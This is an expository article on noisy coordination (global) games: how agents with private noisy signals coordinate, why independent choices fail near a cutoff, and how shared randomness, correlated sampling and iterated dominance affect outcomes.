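# Noisy Coordination Games: Coordinating Without Communication When a Shared Payoff Is Uncertain

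## The game and its assumptions

In a noisy coordination game, agents gain by choosing the same action but cannot communicate while they choose. One action has a fixed payoff. The payoff of the other depends on an unknown number, and each agent has only its own imperfect measurement of that number. Economists call these global games, after Carlsson and van Damme's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and use them to study bank runs, currency attacks and waves of investment. Decision theorists use a closely related game to study how well agents with a shared goal can do when each acts on its own information.

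Suppose two firms send each other records every day, and an AI agent runs each firm's data systems. The records use an old format, but a new one has come out. Tonight each agent must either keep the old format or switch, without exchanging messages with the other agent. Both firms know from experience what the old format is worth, and we set that value to 1. Nobody knows exactly what the new format is worth. Its value, θ (theta), is the parameter of the game and is the same for both firms. Keeping the old format is the safe action, and switching is the risky action.

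### Two payoff tables

The payoffs when only one firm switches are still unspecified, and there are two natural ways to set them. In the matching version, neither firm can read the other's files when the formats differ, so both get nothing from a mismatch (any outcome in which the agents choose different actions). Each cell lists firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

| Matching version | B keeps | B switches |
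|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A switches | 0, 0 | θ, θ |

The game comes from *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (Taylor, 2018), a forum post on decision theory. The title refers to the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. Both firms receive the same payoff in every cell, so their interests never conflict.

In the outside-option version, the old format is worth the same to a firm whatever its partner does, perhaps because the firm uses it mostly for its own archives. A firm that switches alone gets nothing.

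| Outside-option version | B keeps | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| A switches | 0, 1 | θ, θ |

Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to chase a hare alone. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) applies the same table to workers whose effort is useless unless enough colleagues also make an effort, and to states caught in the security dilemma. In the paper's model, the uncertain number is the payoff of the safe action (how many hares there are in the forest), while the payoff of a successful stag hunt is always 1. For any given θ above zero, the two descriptions are equivalent, because dividing every payoff in the outside-option table by θ gives the paper's table with a safe payoff of 1/θ.

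In both versions, the two firms do best together if both switch when θ is above 1 and both keep the old format when θ is below 1. If only one firm switches, both lose everything in the matching version. In the outside-option version, the firm that kept the old format still gets its 1, and only the firm that switched loses.

### Signals and cutoffs

Neither agent sees θ. Each runs its own tests on the new format and gets a signal, which is θ plus an error. In Taylor's set-up, the errors are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between −ε and +ε is equally likely. The noise, ε (epsilon), is the largest error a signal can have. *Global Games*, a survey of the self-interested case by Morris and Shin (2000), starts from bell-shaped errors instead, which have no largest value. In both versions, the agents know the payoff table and how large the errors tend to be.

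A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal. The simplest sensible kind is a cutoff policy, under which a player takes the risky action if and only if the signal is above a fixed number, the cutoff. Since the pair gains from switching when θ exceeds 1, a cutoff of 1 seems right.

Suppose θ is 1.05 and ε is 0.1, and agent A reads 0.97 while agent B reads 1.12. Both readings are within 0.1 of θ, but they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so A keeps the old format and B switches. In the matching version, both get 0. They would have got 1.05 each if both had switched, or 1 each if both had kept the old format. In the outside-option version, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

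Draws like this one are common when θ is near the cutoff of 1. When θ is 1.05, each signal has a 1/4 chance of landing below 1, so the agents mismatch with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. When θ is exactly 1, they mismatch half the time. Outside the band from 0.9 to 1.1, both signals always land on the same side of 1, so the agents never mismatch. Better tests narrow the band, which runs only from 0.99 to 1.01 when ε is 0.01, but the agents still mismatch half the time when θ is in the middle of it. Choosing a different cutoff moves the band but doesn't remove it.

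The agents could eliminate the band, and never mismatch, by agreeing to keep the old format whatever they read. But each would then forgo a gain of θ − 1 whenever the new format is better, and that gain could be large. Taylor proved that no pair of policies does well at every θ if the agents choose independently given their signals. The independence of their errors also matters, because two agents that made the same error would read the same number and, with a shared cutoff, always choose the same format.

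### What the agents may and may not say

"Without communication" here means that Taylor's agents cannot communicate once their signals have arrived. Before the tests, they can talk freely and agree on a cutoff of 1 or any other pair of policies. A single message after the signals arrive would prevent the mismatch in the example, since A could announce its choice and B could copy it. Early talk counts for less when agents are self-interested, because nothing binds them to what they have said.

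In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate without talking by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone involved. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not arrange it, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. He also asked pairs to name heads or tails, with a prize if they named the same one, and 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other said heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a married couple who lose each other in a department store. Both love cappuccino, each knows this about the other, and they meet at the coffee bar.

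Focal points help in the noisy game. A cutoff of 1 stands out, and two agents that had never talked might well both adopt it. But in the example, A and B share that cutoff and still mismatch because they see different numbers, whereas the students all had the same Grand Central Terminal in mind.

Schelling's work also supports a bolder argument about choosing between a better and a worse outcome. If the players know that they would agree on the better outcome if they talked, they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson, in their stag hunt paper, reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality, when the task was to derive it from what each player has reason to do. Their objection seems fair for the outside-option version, but the assumption is much more plausible for agents that truly share a goal and have settled their policies in advance.

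### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when all the agents know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. It is not enough for everybody to know the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each believes that nobody else knows. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge.

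Private signals cannot produce common knowledge that the new format is better, however accurate they are. Suppose, as a very favourable case, that θ is 1.45, ε is 0.1, and both agents read exactly 1.45. Before the agents received their signals, lower values of θ were also possible. The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. A knows that θ is at least 1.35, so A knows that switching is better for the pair.
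2. A knows that B's reading is at least 1.25, and even an agent that had read 1.25 would put θ at 1.15 or more. So A knows that B knows.
3. But if B had read 1.25, it would have to allow that A had read 1.05, and an agent that had read 1.05 would have to allow that θ was 0.95. So A does not know that B knows that A knows.

Each additional "knows that" lowers the bound by 2ε. With ε at 0.01, the chain holds for 22 levels instead of two before it fails.

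Perfect coordination requires common knowledge (Morris and Shin, 1996, *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*). The agents need common knowledge of what they will do, which need not depend on θ. For example, two agents that have agreed always to keep the old format coordinate perfectly even if they know nothing about the new one. They have difficulty only when they want to make the same choice and also let that choice depend on θ.

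Some philosophers doubt that reasonable agents need common knowledge to coordinate. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, examines two well-known models, including one in which generals must attack together but can communicate only unreliably. In these models agents coordinate only if they have common knowledge that they will, so the models predict failure in situations where it would be rational to coordinate. Lederman attributes this mainly to the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. This is a serious objection to any result that relies on endless reasoning about what others think. It does not affect the 3/8 chance of a mismatch calculated above, because that figure follows from where the signals fall and would be the same for two devices that cannot reason, such as thermostats.

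### Dominance, payoff and risk

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Without noise, both agents know θ. When θ is above 1, each table then has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, one where both keep and one where both switch. Game theorists have several ways of comparing such equilibria.

An action is dominant when it is best whatever the other agent does, and a dominance region is a range of θ in which one action is dominant. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to an opponent that is equally likely to take either action (Yildiz, *Global Games*, MIT lecture, 2024).

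| | Matching version | Outside-option version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action is dominant | θ below 0 | θ below 1 |
| Risky action is dominant | never | never |
| Both switching is payoff-dominant | θ above 1 | θ above 1 |
| Risky action is risk-dominant | θ above 1 | θ above 2 |

The last row follows from the average payoffs against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Switching yields θ/2 in both versions. Keeping yields 1/2 in the matching version, where the safe action also needs a partner, and 1 in the outside-option version. So in the matching version, both payoff and risk favor switching at every θ above 1. In the outside-option version, payoff favors switching but risk favors keeping when θ is between 1 and 2. If θ is 1.5, an agent in the matching version should switch if it thinks the other will switch with probability above 40%. In the outside-option version the threshold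 is 67%, and it rises to 95% when θ is 1.05.

Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the other person will accept, and Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. The outside-option table poses the same problem when θ is about 1.11. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both criteria in a 1988 book, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance but admitted that the justification was questionable. Harsanyi reversed the ranking in 1995. The question is still open, and *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) proposes a new criterion based on how salient each option is relative to the other.

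In both versions of the game in the table, switching is never dominant, because a firm that switches alone gets nothing however good the new format is. For self-interested agents, the standard theory needs a dominance region at each end of the range of θ. In their survey, Morris and Shin get both regions from slightly different payoffs, in which investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out yields 0. Staying out is then dominant when θ is below 0, investing is dominant when θ is above 1, and there are two equilibria between those values. The data-format game has the same structure if we assume that above some very high θ the new format is worth having even without a partner.

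### Two ways to fail

The mismatch near a cutoff is one kind of coordination failure, caused by noise. It happens only in a narrow band of θ, and it can occur even when agents want exactly the same thing. More accurate signals narrow the band.

Over-caution is a different problem, in which all the agents take the safe action although each would get more if they all took the risky one. Suppose that in the outside-option version θ is 1.5, ε is 0.1, and both agents use a cutoff of 2, the point at which switching becomes risk-dominant. Both signals fall between 1.4 and 1.6, so both agents keep the old format and get 1 each instead of 1.5. Neither misread the situation, and neither could have done better alone, since an agent that switched by itself would have got 0. Reducing ε to 0.001 would not change the outcome. Morris and Shin describe bank runs and financial crises similarly, as bad outcomes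 that people cause by acting on their beliefs about what others are doing, though all would be better off if everyone held back.

Agents can also be over-cautious in the matching version. Both keeping is still an equilibrium when θ is 1.5, so a pair used to keeping could continue to do so. But over-caution is harder to justify in this version, because a 50% chance that the other agent will switch is enough reason to switch.

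Two firms that choose different formats have visibly failed to coordinate. Two firms that both use the old format when the new one would give them a higher payoff have also failed, but they would count as a success in an experiment that measured only how often agents chose alike. Both failures show up in the shortfall, which is the best payoff available at the true θ minus the agents' expected payoff. The shortfall is 0.5 per firm for the over-cautious pair at θ = 1.5, and about 0.4 for the pair with a cutoff of 1 in the matching version, at θ = 1.05 and ε = 0.1.

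## Independent choices and shared randomness when agents have the same goal

In the matching version, every player always gets the same payoff. Economists call such games common-payoff games and study them in team theory. Many applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error, also give every program the same payoff, according to *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022).

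*Buridan's ass in coordination games* contains two proofs about how much such agents can lose because of noise when θ lies between 0 and 2. If the agents choose independently, there is always some θ at which they lose at least 0.5 on average, even if their signals are accurate to a millionth. If both can also see the same random number, their worst loss shrinks toward zero as the signals improve.

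### Why independent choices fail at some θ

The noise ε can be any value above zero, and the two agents can use any policies. An agent may use several cutoffs, or toss its own coin when a reading is close. The only condition is that the agents choose independently, meaning that once θ is fixed, A's action carries no information about B's.

Let a(θ) be the probability that agent A switches when the true value is θ, averaged over the signals A might get. The proof has four steps.

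1. The function a(θ) has no jumps, even if A's policy does. With ε = 0.1, A's signal falls between 0.90 and 1.10 when θ is 1, and between 0.91 and 1.11 when θ is 1.01. The two ranges overlap except for a twentieth of their length, so a(θ) can differ by at most 0.05 between them. In general, moving θ by d changes a(θ) by at most d/(2ε).
2. Suppose a(0) is 1/2 or more. At θ = 0 the pair earns something only if both keep the old format, which happens at most half the time and pays 1. The best available payoff is 1, so the shortfall is at least 0.5.
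3. Suppose a(2) is 1/2 or less. At θ = 2 the pair gets at most 1 when A keeps and at most 2 when A switches, so it averages at most 1.5. The best available payoff is 2, and the shortfall is again at least 0.5.
4. In every other case, a(θ) starts below 1/2 at θ = 0 and ends above 1/2 at θ = 2. A function without jumps must take every value in between, so a(θ) equals exactly 1/2 at some θ. At that θ, A is in effect flipping a fair coin that B cannot see. Whatever B does, the two match half the time. The pair gets at most the larger of 1 and θ when they match and nothing when they don't, so it loses at least 0.5.

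More accurate tests make a(θ) rise more steeply, but it must still pass through 1/2. A policy can avoid this only if its a(θ) never rises. Always keeping the old format is one such policy, but it fails at θ = 2.

The argument uses only A's noise. Even if B knew θ exactly, the pair would still lose 0.5 at some value of θ, because B would not know which side of A's cutoff A's reading fell on. The errors need not be uniform, since bell-shaped errors also make a(θ) continuous. Taylor adds that noise isn't strictly necessary, because two agents that see θ perfectly have the same problem if their probability of switching varies continuously with θ and they randomize separately.

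By this worst-case standard, the obvious policy, a shared cutoff of 1, is close to the best one. With ε = 0.1, its largest shortfall is about 0.503, which occurs when θ is just above 1. No independent pair of policies can keep the largest shortfall below 0.5.

### The worst case and the average

A guarantee at every θ is a demanding standard. When both agents use a cutoff of 1 and θ is within ε of it, each agent switches with probability

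p = (θ − 1 + ε) / (2ε)

and the agents mismatch with probability 2p(1 − p).

Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. It falls in the band with probability ε, since the band has length 2ε and the whole range has length 2. Within the band, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and 2p(1 − p) averages 1/3 over those values. So the agents mismatch with probability ε/3, or about 3.3% when ε is 0.1. The average shortfall is slightly larger, at ε/3 + ε²/12, or 0.034 when ε is 0.1, because the agents sometimes both choose the worse format and because a mismatch when θ is above 1 reduces the payoff by more than 1. A pair that always kept the old format would have an average shortfall of 0.25.

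So a pair that knows θ is uniform loses little from mismatches. It can do slightly better by lowering the cutoff to 1 − ε/3, but the improvement is less than 0.001 at ε = 0.1. The gain comes from moving the band where mismatches occur to lower values of θ, since a mismatch forfeits θ whenever θ is above 1.

The average can be very misleading if θ tends to fall near the cutoff, which can happen even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a supplier licenses the new format and sets the fee so that customers come out barely ahead. Then θ is close to 1 every night, and two agents with a cutoff of 1 mismatch on nearly half of all nights. If they knew about the pricing, they could move the cutoff to 1.3 and lose almost nothing, because the two formats are worth nearly the same. But moving the cutoff helps only if the agents know where θ is likely to be. With a cutoff of 1.3, the shortfall at θ = 1.3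 is 0.725, because the agents mismatch half the time and both keep the inferior format a quarter of the time.

### One random cutoff for both agents

Suppose both agents can see the same random number that is independent of θ, such as a lottery result. They agree in advance to convert it into a cutoff distributed uniformly between 1 and 1 + w, and each compares its own signal with that cutoff.

In the earlier example, the agents read 0.97 and 1.12, and a fixed cutoff of 1 led them to choose different formats. If w is 0.45, they mismatch only if the random cutoff falls below 1.12, which has a probability of about 27%. Otherwise both keep the old format and get 1 each.

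Two kinds of loss limit what the agents can achieve at any given θ.

- They mismatch if the cutoff falls between their signals. The signals are never more than 2ε apart, so this happens with probability at most 2ε/w.
- They may both choose the worse format. If θ is above 1, both may keep the old format because the random cutoff came out high, but this cannot happen once θ exceeds 1 + w + ε, so it costs at most w + ε. If θ is below 1, both switch only if θ is within ε of 1, which costs less than ε.

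The shortfall is therefore at most 2ε/w + w + ε at every θ. Widening the interval makes mismatches rarer but leads the agents to pass up larger gains. The bound is smallest when w is √(2ε), where it equals 2√(2ε) + ε. For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.29, and for ε = 0.0001 it is about 0.028. Making the signals a hundred times as accurate thus lowers the bound by a factor of about ten, while for independent agents it stays at 0.5.

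Taylor's own version centers the interval on 1 and makes it 2√ε wide, which gives a slightly better bound of 2√ε + ε. The published proof wrongly assumes that the agents always get at least 1 when they match. They get less if both switch when θ is just below 1. The bound still holds because, with the random cutoff, both switch only if θ is no more than √ε + ε below 1, so the loss is correspondingly small.

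The bound is also loose, because two signals are on average 2ε/3 apart, not 2ε. The table compares a fixed cutoff of 1 with a random cutoff between 1 and 1 + √(2ε). The averages are for θ distributed uniformly between 0 and 2.

| Shortfall | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, worst θ | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random cutoff, guaranteed bound | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.028 |
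| Random cutoff, actual worst θ | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Fixed cutoff, average θ | 0.034 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| Random cutoff, average θ | 0.055 | 0.0051 | 0.00005 |

At ε = 0.1 the guarantee is too weak to be useful, although the policy does reasonably well. The last two rows show that using a random cutoff to protect against a bad θ makes the average loss about 50% larger than with a fixed cutoff, but both losses are small.

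The agents don't need much randomness. With ε = 0.01, they could toss one shared coin and use a cutoff of 1 for heads and 1.02 for tails. No θ is close enough to both cutoffs to cause a mismatch at both, so the agents mismatch at most a quarter of the time instead of half.

A shared random number can also help agents that improve their policies in small steps. Suppose both agents know θ is 1.5, both are used to keeping the old format, and each gradually raises its own probability p of switching. If they randomize separately, their expected payoff is 1.5p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 0.4 before rising to 1.5 at p = 1. Taylor expects dips like this to obstruct attempts to derive the best joint policy from conditions on each small change. If a shared random number decides when both switch, their expected payoff is 1 + 0.5p, which rises steadily from 1 to 1.5.

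### More agents and more actions

Taylor extends the result to any finite game with a common payoff. Suppose there are n agents and m profiles, where a profile is one possible combination of the agents' actions. Each agent has its own estimate of every profile's payoff, and every estimate is within ε of the true value.

Each agent uses the softmax rule to turn its estimates into probabilities, giving a profile with estimated payoff v a probability proportional to exp(cv). The constant c sets how strongly the rule favors profiles with higher estimated payoffs. The agent then lays the m probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in an agreed order, and plays its part in the profile whose segment contains the shared random number. Since the agents' estimates are similar, their segments nearly coincide, so the shared number usually selects the same profile for all of them.

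There are again two sources of loss. Softmax sometimes selects an inferior profile, which lowers the payoff by at most m/(ec) on average, where e is about 2.718. The agents also fail to pick the same profile with probability at most nm(exp(2cε) − 1), and such a failure lowers the payoff by at most the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. A larger c reduces the first loss and increases the second. If c is proportional to 1/√ε, both losses shrink like √ε as ε approaches 0.

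However, the guarantee is weak for realistic noise. In the two-firm game, with four profiles and payoffs between 0 and 2, the bound at ε = 0.0001 is about 0.14 even with the best c, which is five times the bound for the random cutoff. m also grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so their signals would have to be extremely accurate for the theorem to guarantee anything.

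### Whether the agents need randomness

Several commenters on Taylor's post doubted that randomness helped. One suggested that the agents could agree on a value such as 0.5 in advance instead of waiting for a random number. Every value of the random number has some θ at which the agents do badly, so drawing it at random seemed to gain nothing.

Replies in the thread pointed out that an agreed value of 0.5 is just a fixed cutoff, so there is one θ at which the pair loses 0.5 on average every time it plays. With a random cutoff, each draw still has a bad θ, but it differs from draw to draw, so any given θ is bad for only a small share of draws. The guarantee therefore holds for the worst θ, but only on average over draws. Another commenter observed that people cautious enough to care about the worst draw as well would gain nothing from this guarantee.

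Taylor concedes much to the objectors, concluding that two agents do not need randomness if they share a prior, meaning a probability distribution over θ that both accept before seeing any signal. The average payoff from a random cutoff is the average of what the individual cutoffs would earn under that prior, so some fixed cutoff must do at least as well. The agents can work out which one and agree on it.

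Randomness helps in two other situations. The first is when somebody who knows the agents' policies chooses θ to hurt them. One commenter concluded that the agents benefit from sharing anything an adversary can't see, whether or not it is random. *Dicey Games*, by Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, gives a simple example. Three teammates and an opponent each call heads or tails, and the team wins only if all four calls match. Teammates who flip separate coins win 1/8 of the time, but if they all use one coin hidden from the opponent, they win 1/2 of the time. If they followed a fixed plan, such as always calling heads, an opponent who knew the plan would beat them every round.

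In the other situation there is no adversary, but the environment is too complicated for anyone to write down a trustworthy prior. Taylor compares it to Quicksort, a method for sorting a list by repeatedly picking one element and dividing the rest into smaller and larger ones. Most programmers don't know what lists to expect, so they can't choose the dividing elements to suit them, but if they pick at random the method is fast on average for every list.

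The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether good performance at every θ is worth the tradeoff. The answer depends on how much the agents know about where θ comes from. In the licensing example, agents that understood the supplier's pricing would do best with a well-placed fixed cutoff, while agents that faced a new supplier every week would benefit more from a random one.

In either case the random number must be independent of θ. If the supplier could read the number before setting the fee, it could place θ exactly at the cutoff, and the agents would again mismatch half the time. The same could happen if the agents kept one cutoff for a year, since anyone who watched the prices at which they chose differently could estimate the cutoff.

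### Buridan's principle

The donkey in Taylor's title also appears in an older argument about one decision-maker. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) places the donkey somewhere between two bales of hay. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. If the laws of physics are continuous, the donkey's position an hour later is a continuous function of where it started, so some starting points must leave it between the bales. The same holds for any longer period, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. Lamport concludes that nothing can be guaranteed to make a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity within a fixed time.

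Both proofs use the fact that a continuous function can't get from one value to another without passing through the middle. In Lamport's proof the middle is a single agent that hasn't decided, whereas in Taylor's it is a probability of one half, and each agent may have acted promptly and decisively. Strictly speaking, Lamport's principle also applies to each of Taylor's agents, since comparing a reading with a cutoff is a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity.

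Lamport rejects the common suggestion that random disturbances would rescue the donkey, in the way that vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. He argues that vibrations only stop somebody from balancing the ball deliberately. If the ball's position is already random, a vibration is as likely to keep it on the edge as to push it off. Private coin flips don't solve the problem for Taylor's agents either, but a shared coin flip does. Lamport also rejects removing the decision by having a driver at a railway crossing always wait for the train, because nobody will wait for a train that is an hour away. Always keeping the old format has the same defect.

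Lamport's computer example comes closest to a mismatch. A processor regularly checks the voltage on a wire to see whether another device has raised a flag. Zero volts means no and five volts means yes. If the processor checks while the voltage is changing, some wire may end up at 2.5 volts, which some circuits will read as no and others as yes. Engineers have the processor wait a little longer before using the answer, because the chance that the voltage is still in between falls exponentially with time.

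Waiting works in a computer because all the circuits read the same wire and agree once it has settled. Taylor's agents have no common wire, so extra time only lets them run more tests, which narrows the band but doesn't remove it.

### Correlated sampling

Computer scientists have studied a more general form of the random-cutoff device, called correlated sampling. Two players each have their own probability distribution over the same set of options, and each must pick an option at random according to that distribution. They can't communicate, but they share a source of randomness and want to pick the same option as often as possible.

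Suppose that each firm has a shortlist of nine acceptable formats out of ten, that the lists have eight formats in common, and that each agent must choose each of its nine with equal probability. If the agents choose independently, they agree only 8 times in 81, or about 10% of the time. Instead, they can use a shared random number to shuffle all ten formats into one order, and each can take the first format in that order that is on its own list. They then disagree only if the first format in the order is one of the two that appear on a single list, which happens 20% of the time. The same method works for any pair of lists. A fixed order would produce agreement for most pairs of lists but would always fail for some, just as a fixed cutoff always fails for some θ.

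With known methods, the two agents disagree with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ), however many options there are. Here δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the agents' two distributions give to any event. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method can guarantee a lower probability of disagreement for every pair of distributions. In the shortlist example, δ is 1/9, so the formula gives 20%, and the paper's results show that no strategy can beat this for lists of that kind.

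With only two actions, agents can do better than the general formula. If their signals lead them to switch with probabilities of 60% and 63%, a shared random cutoff makes them disagree exactly 3% of the time, which equals δ and is the lowest rate possible. The general result is more useful for Taylor's extension to many agents and actions. Replacing the segments on a line with correlated sampling would remove the factor m from the bound on mismatches, because disagreement under correlated sampling does not grow with the number of options.

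The obstacle may be computing time. *Stability is Stable* (2023) lists as an open question whether correlated sampling can be efficient in general. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses correlated sampling to make two runs of an algorithm select the same actions, and the running time of this step grows exponentially with the number of separate choices.

### Replicable learning algorithms

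Two laboratories face a closely related problem when they run the same analysis on separate samples from one population and want identical results, even though their samples differ slightly. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm ρ-reproducible if two runs with the same random string but independent samples give exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. Later papers say "replicable" instead. The unknown population corresponds to θ, a laboratory's sample to an agent's signal, and the output to the action.

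Suppose the laboratories are estimating what share of a population has some trait, and their estimates are within 0.002 of each other. Rounding to the nearest few percent usually gives both the same answer, but not if a rounding boundary falls between their estimates. In the method of Impagliazzo and colleagues, both laboratories shift the whole grid of boundaries by the same random amount. If the boundaries are 0.04 apart, one of them falls between the two estimates with probability at most 0.002/0.04, or 5%. This is the same calculation as 2ε/w for the random cutoff, with the same compromise. A coarser grid makes the laboratories agree more often but can move each result further from its estimate, by up to 0.02 here.

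The resemblance is even closer in their algorithm for finding all the items that make up more than a certain fraction of a population. The algorithm draws this fraction at random from a small interval, so no item is likely to lie right at the boundary.

This kind of agreement takes a lot of data. In one of their test problems, the task is to decide whether a coin is biased towards heads or tails by at least a given amount. Making the answer replicable multiplies the number of tosses by about 1/ρ², which is on the order of 10,000 for 99% agreement, and they prove that no method can avoid this. The data requirement grows in the same way in the coordination game. If each agent's signal is an average over many tests, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so with a fixed w the agents need four times as many tests to halve their mismatches.

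Without a common random string, there are impossibility results similar to Taylor's. In *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) showed that for some learning tasks, no algorithm can reliably give the same output on two samples if the runs randomize separately. For some tasks, the chance of agreement must stay below 1%, even though shared randomness permits 99% agreement on the same tasks. Taylor's proof uses an intermediate-value argument to show that A is undecided at some θ on a line. Chase and colleagues use a theorem that extends this argument to many dimensions to find a population on which separate runs often disagree.

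As a partial remedy, they also showed how to convert any algorithm that gives the same output on different samples at some minimum rate into one whose output almost always comes from a short list. The list depends on the population but not on the sample. A third party that exchanges data with both firms could then support every format on the list, but this wouldn't help two firms that need to match each other.

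Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, study how much shared randomness is needed for agreement. Without any, the guaranteed chance of agreement is at most 1/2 for every non-trivial task, the same figure as in Taylor's game. For a task that reaches this limit, their theorem implies that eight shared random bits are enough for 99% agreement, and each further bit halves the remaining disagreement. Agents that can arrange to share any random bits should therefore be able to share enough.

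Shared randomness can still be awkward to arrange. Chase and colleagues note that two runs may be unable to use the same randomness if they take place far apart or if nobody recorded it. Even a shared random string isn't sufficient if the runs use it differently. Impagliazzo and colleagues ran into this problem with an algorithm made of several subroutines, one of which uses more or fewer random bits depending on the data. After that subroutine, two runs would be reading from different places in the string, and their later choices would no longer match. Their solution is to reserve a separate stretch of the string for each subroutine, so that each one starts reading at the same place in both runs.

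## How private noise selects one outcome among self-interested agents

In the outside-option version, the old format pays 1 with or without a partner, and each firm cares only about its own payoff. When both firms know θ and it is above 1, both firms switching and both firms keeping the old format are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not favor either.

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson showed that small private errors can select one outcome. If each agent sees θ with a little noise, and very high and very low values of θ are possible, then repeatedly ruling out bad choices leaves each agent with a single policy. As the noise shrinks, agents following that policy come to choose the risk-dominant action. The two firms would therefore switch only when θ is about 2 or more.

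### Why noise alone is not enough

Suppose firm B never switches. Then firm A gets nothing by switching at any θ, so A should never switch either. "Always keep" is therefore an equilibrium at any noise level. Only an agent that would switch even if its partner never did could break this equilibrium.

The game has no such agent yet, because a firm never gains by switching alone. So we assume that when θ is 4 or more, a firm that switches gets θ whatever its partner does. The game then has a dominance region for switching, as well as the one for keeping when θ is below 1.

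Values above 4 may be rare, but Morris and Shin point out that the possibility of the other player having a dominant action affects behavior no matter how accurate the signals are.

### Deleting dominated actions

Suppose the errors are uniform with ε = 0.1, and that before their tests the agents consider every value of θ equally likely over a range that extends well into both dominance regions (a flat prior). An agent that reads x then considers θ equally likely to be anywhere between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1.

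An action is strictly dominated at a given signal if the other action has a higher expected payoff there, whatever policy the partner uses. A rational agent never takes a strictly dominated action. If both agents know this about each other, they can delete these choices and check whether others have become dominated. Game theorists call this iterated deletion of dominated strategies.

From below, the deletion goes as follows.

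1. An agent that reads less than 1 expects θ to be less than 1. Even a partner that was sure to switch could not make switching worthwhile, so we delete switching at every signal below 1.
2. An agent that reads 1.05 now knows that its partner keeps the old format at readings below 1. The best it can hope for is that the partner switches at every reading above 1. But there is a 28% chance that the partner read less than 1, so switching yields at most 0.77 on average. The same reasoning eliminates switching at every signal up to 1.109.
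3. With 1.109 in place of 1, the argument reaches 1.192, and the next round reaches 1.261.

A similar process runs downward from the other end.

1. An agent that reads 3.95 has about a one-in-four chance that θ is at least 4. Since switching would then pay at least 4 even without a partner, it yields about 1 on average in the worst case. At any higher signal it yields more, so we delete keeping at every signal above 3.95.
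2. An agent that reads 3.90 knows that its partner switches at readings above 3.95. At worst, the partner keeps at every reading below that. There is a 28% chance that the partner read more than 3.95, so switching yields at least 1.1. Keeping is now dominated at every signal down to 3.892.
3. The next round takes this bound down to 3.836.

After ten rounds from each starting point, the bounds are about 1.55 and 3.42. Each round moves a bound by less than 2ε, so more accurate signals require more rounds.

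How agents would act at θ = 4 therefore affects how they act at much lower values. An agent that reads 2.5 is certain that θ is below 4 and that its partner knows this too, but it cannot extend this chain of "knows that" indefinitely, for the reason given in the discussion of common knowledge. In their stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson call this effect the remote influence of the extreme regions. They also describe the chain in Rousseau's terms, with a hunter who abandons the stag because another hunter may think that a third may think, and so on, that there are enough hares to make the stag not worth hunting.

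### Where the two bounds meet

Each bound keeps moving until it reaches a signal x* at which an agent would be indifferent between switching and keeping if its partner switched above x* and kept below it. To find where the process ends, we need to find every such signal.

Suppose an agent reads x*, and write θ as x* + t, where t is equally likely to be anything between −ε and ε. Given θ, the partner reads more than x* with probability (t + ε)/(2ε). The expected payoff from switching is therefore the average over t of

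(x* + t)(t + ε) / (2ε)

The average of t is 0 and the average of t² is ε²/3, so this comes to x*/2 + ε/6. Keeping yields 1. Setting the two equal gives

x* = 2 − ε/3

There is only one solution, so the lower and upper bounds meet there. With ε = 0.1, both agents switch if they read more than 1.967 and keep if they read less. Every other policy has been eliminated, including "always keep". As ε approaches 0, the cutoff approaches 2, the value above which switching is risk-dominant.

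The x*/2 in the derivation appears because the partner is equally likely to have read a higher or a lower number. The small extra term appears because the partner tends to switch when θ is high, which is also when a joint switch is worth most. This second effect is absent in the stag hunt model of van Damme and Carlsson because the unknown number is the payoff of the safe action. A hunter goes after the stag if its estimate of the safe payoff is below exactly 1/2, however large the noise, and this threshold corresponds to θ = 2.

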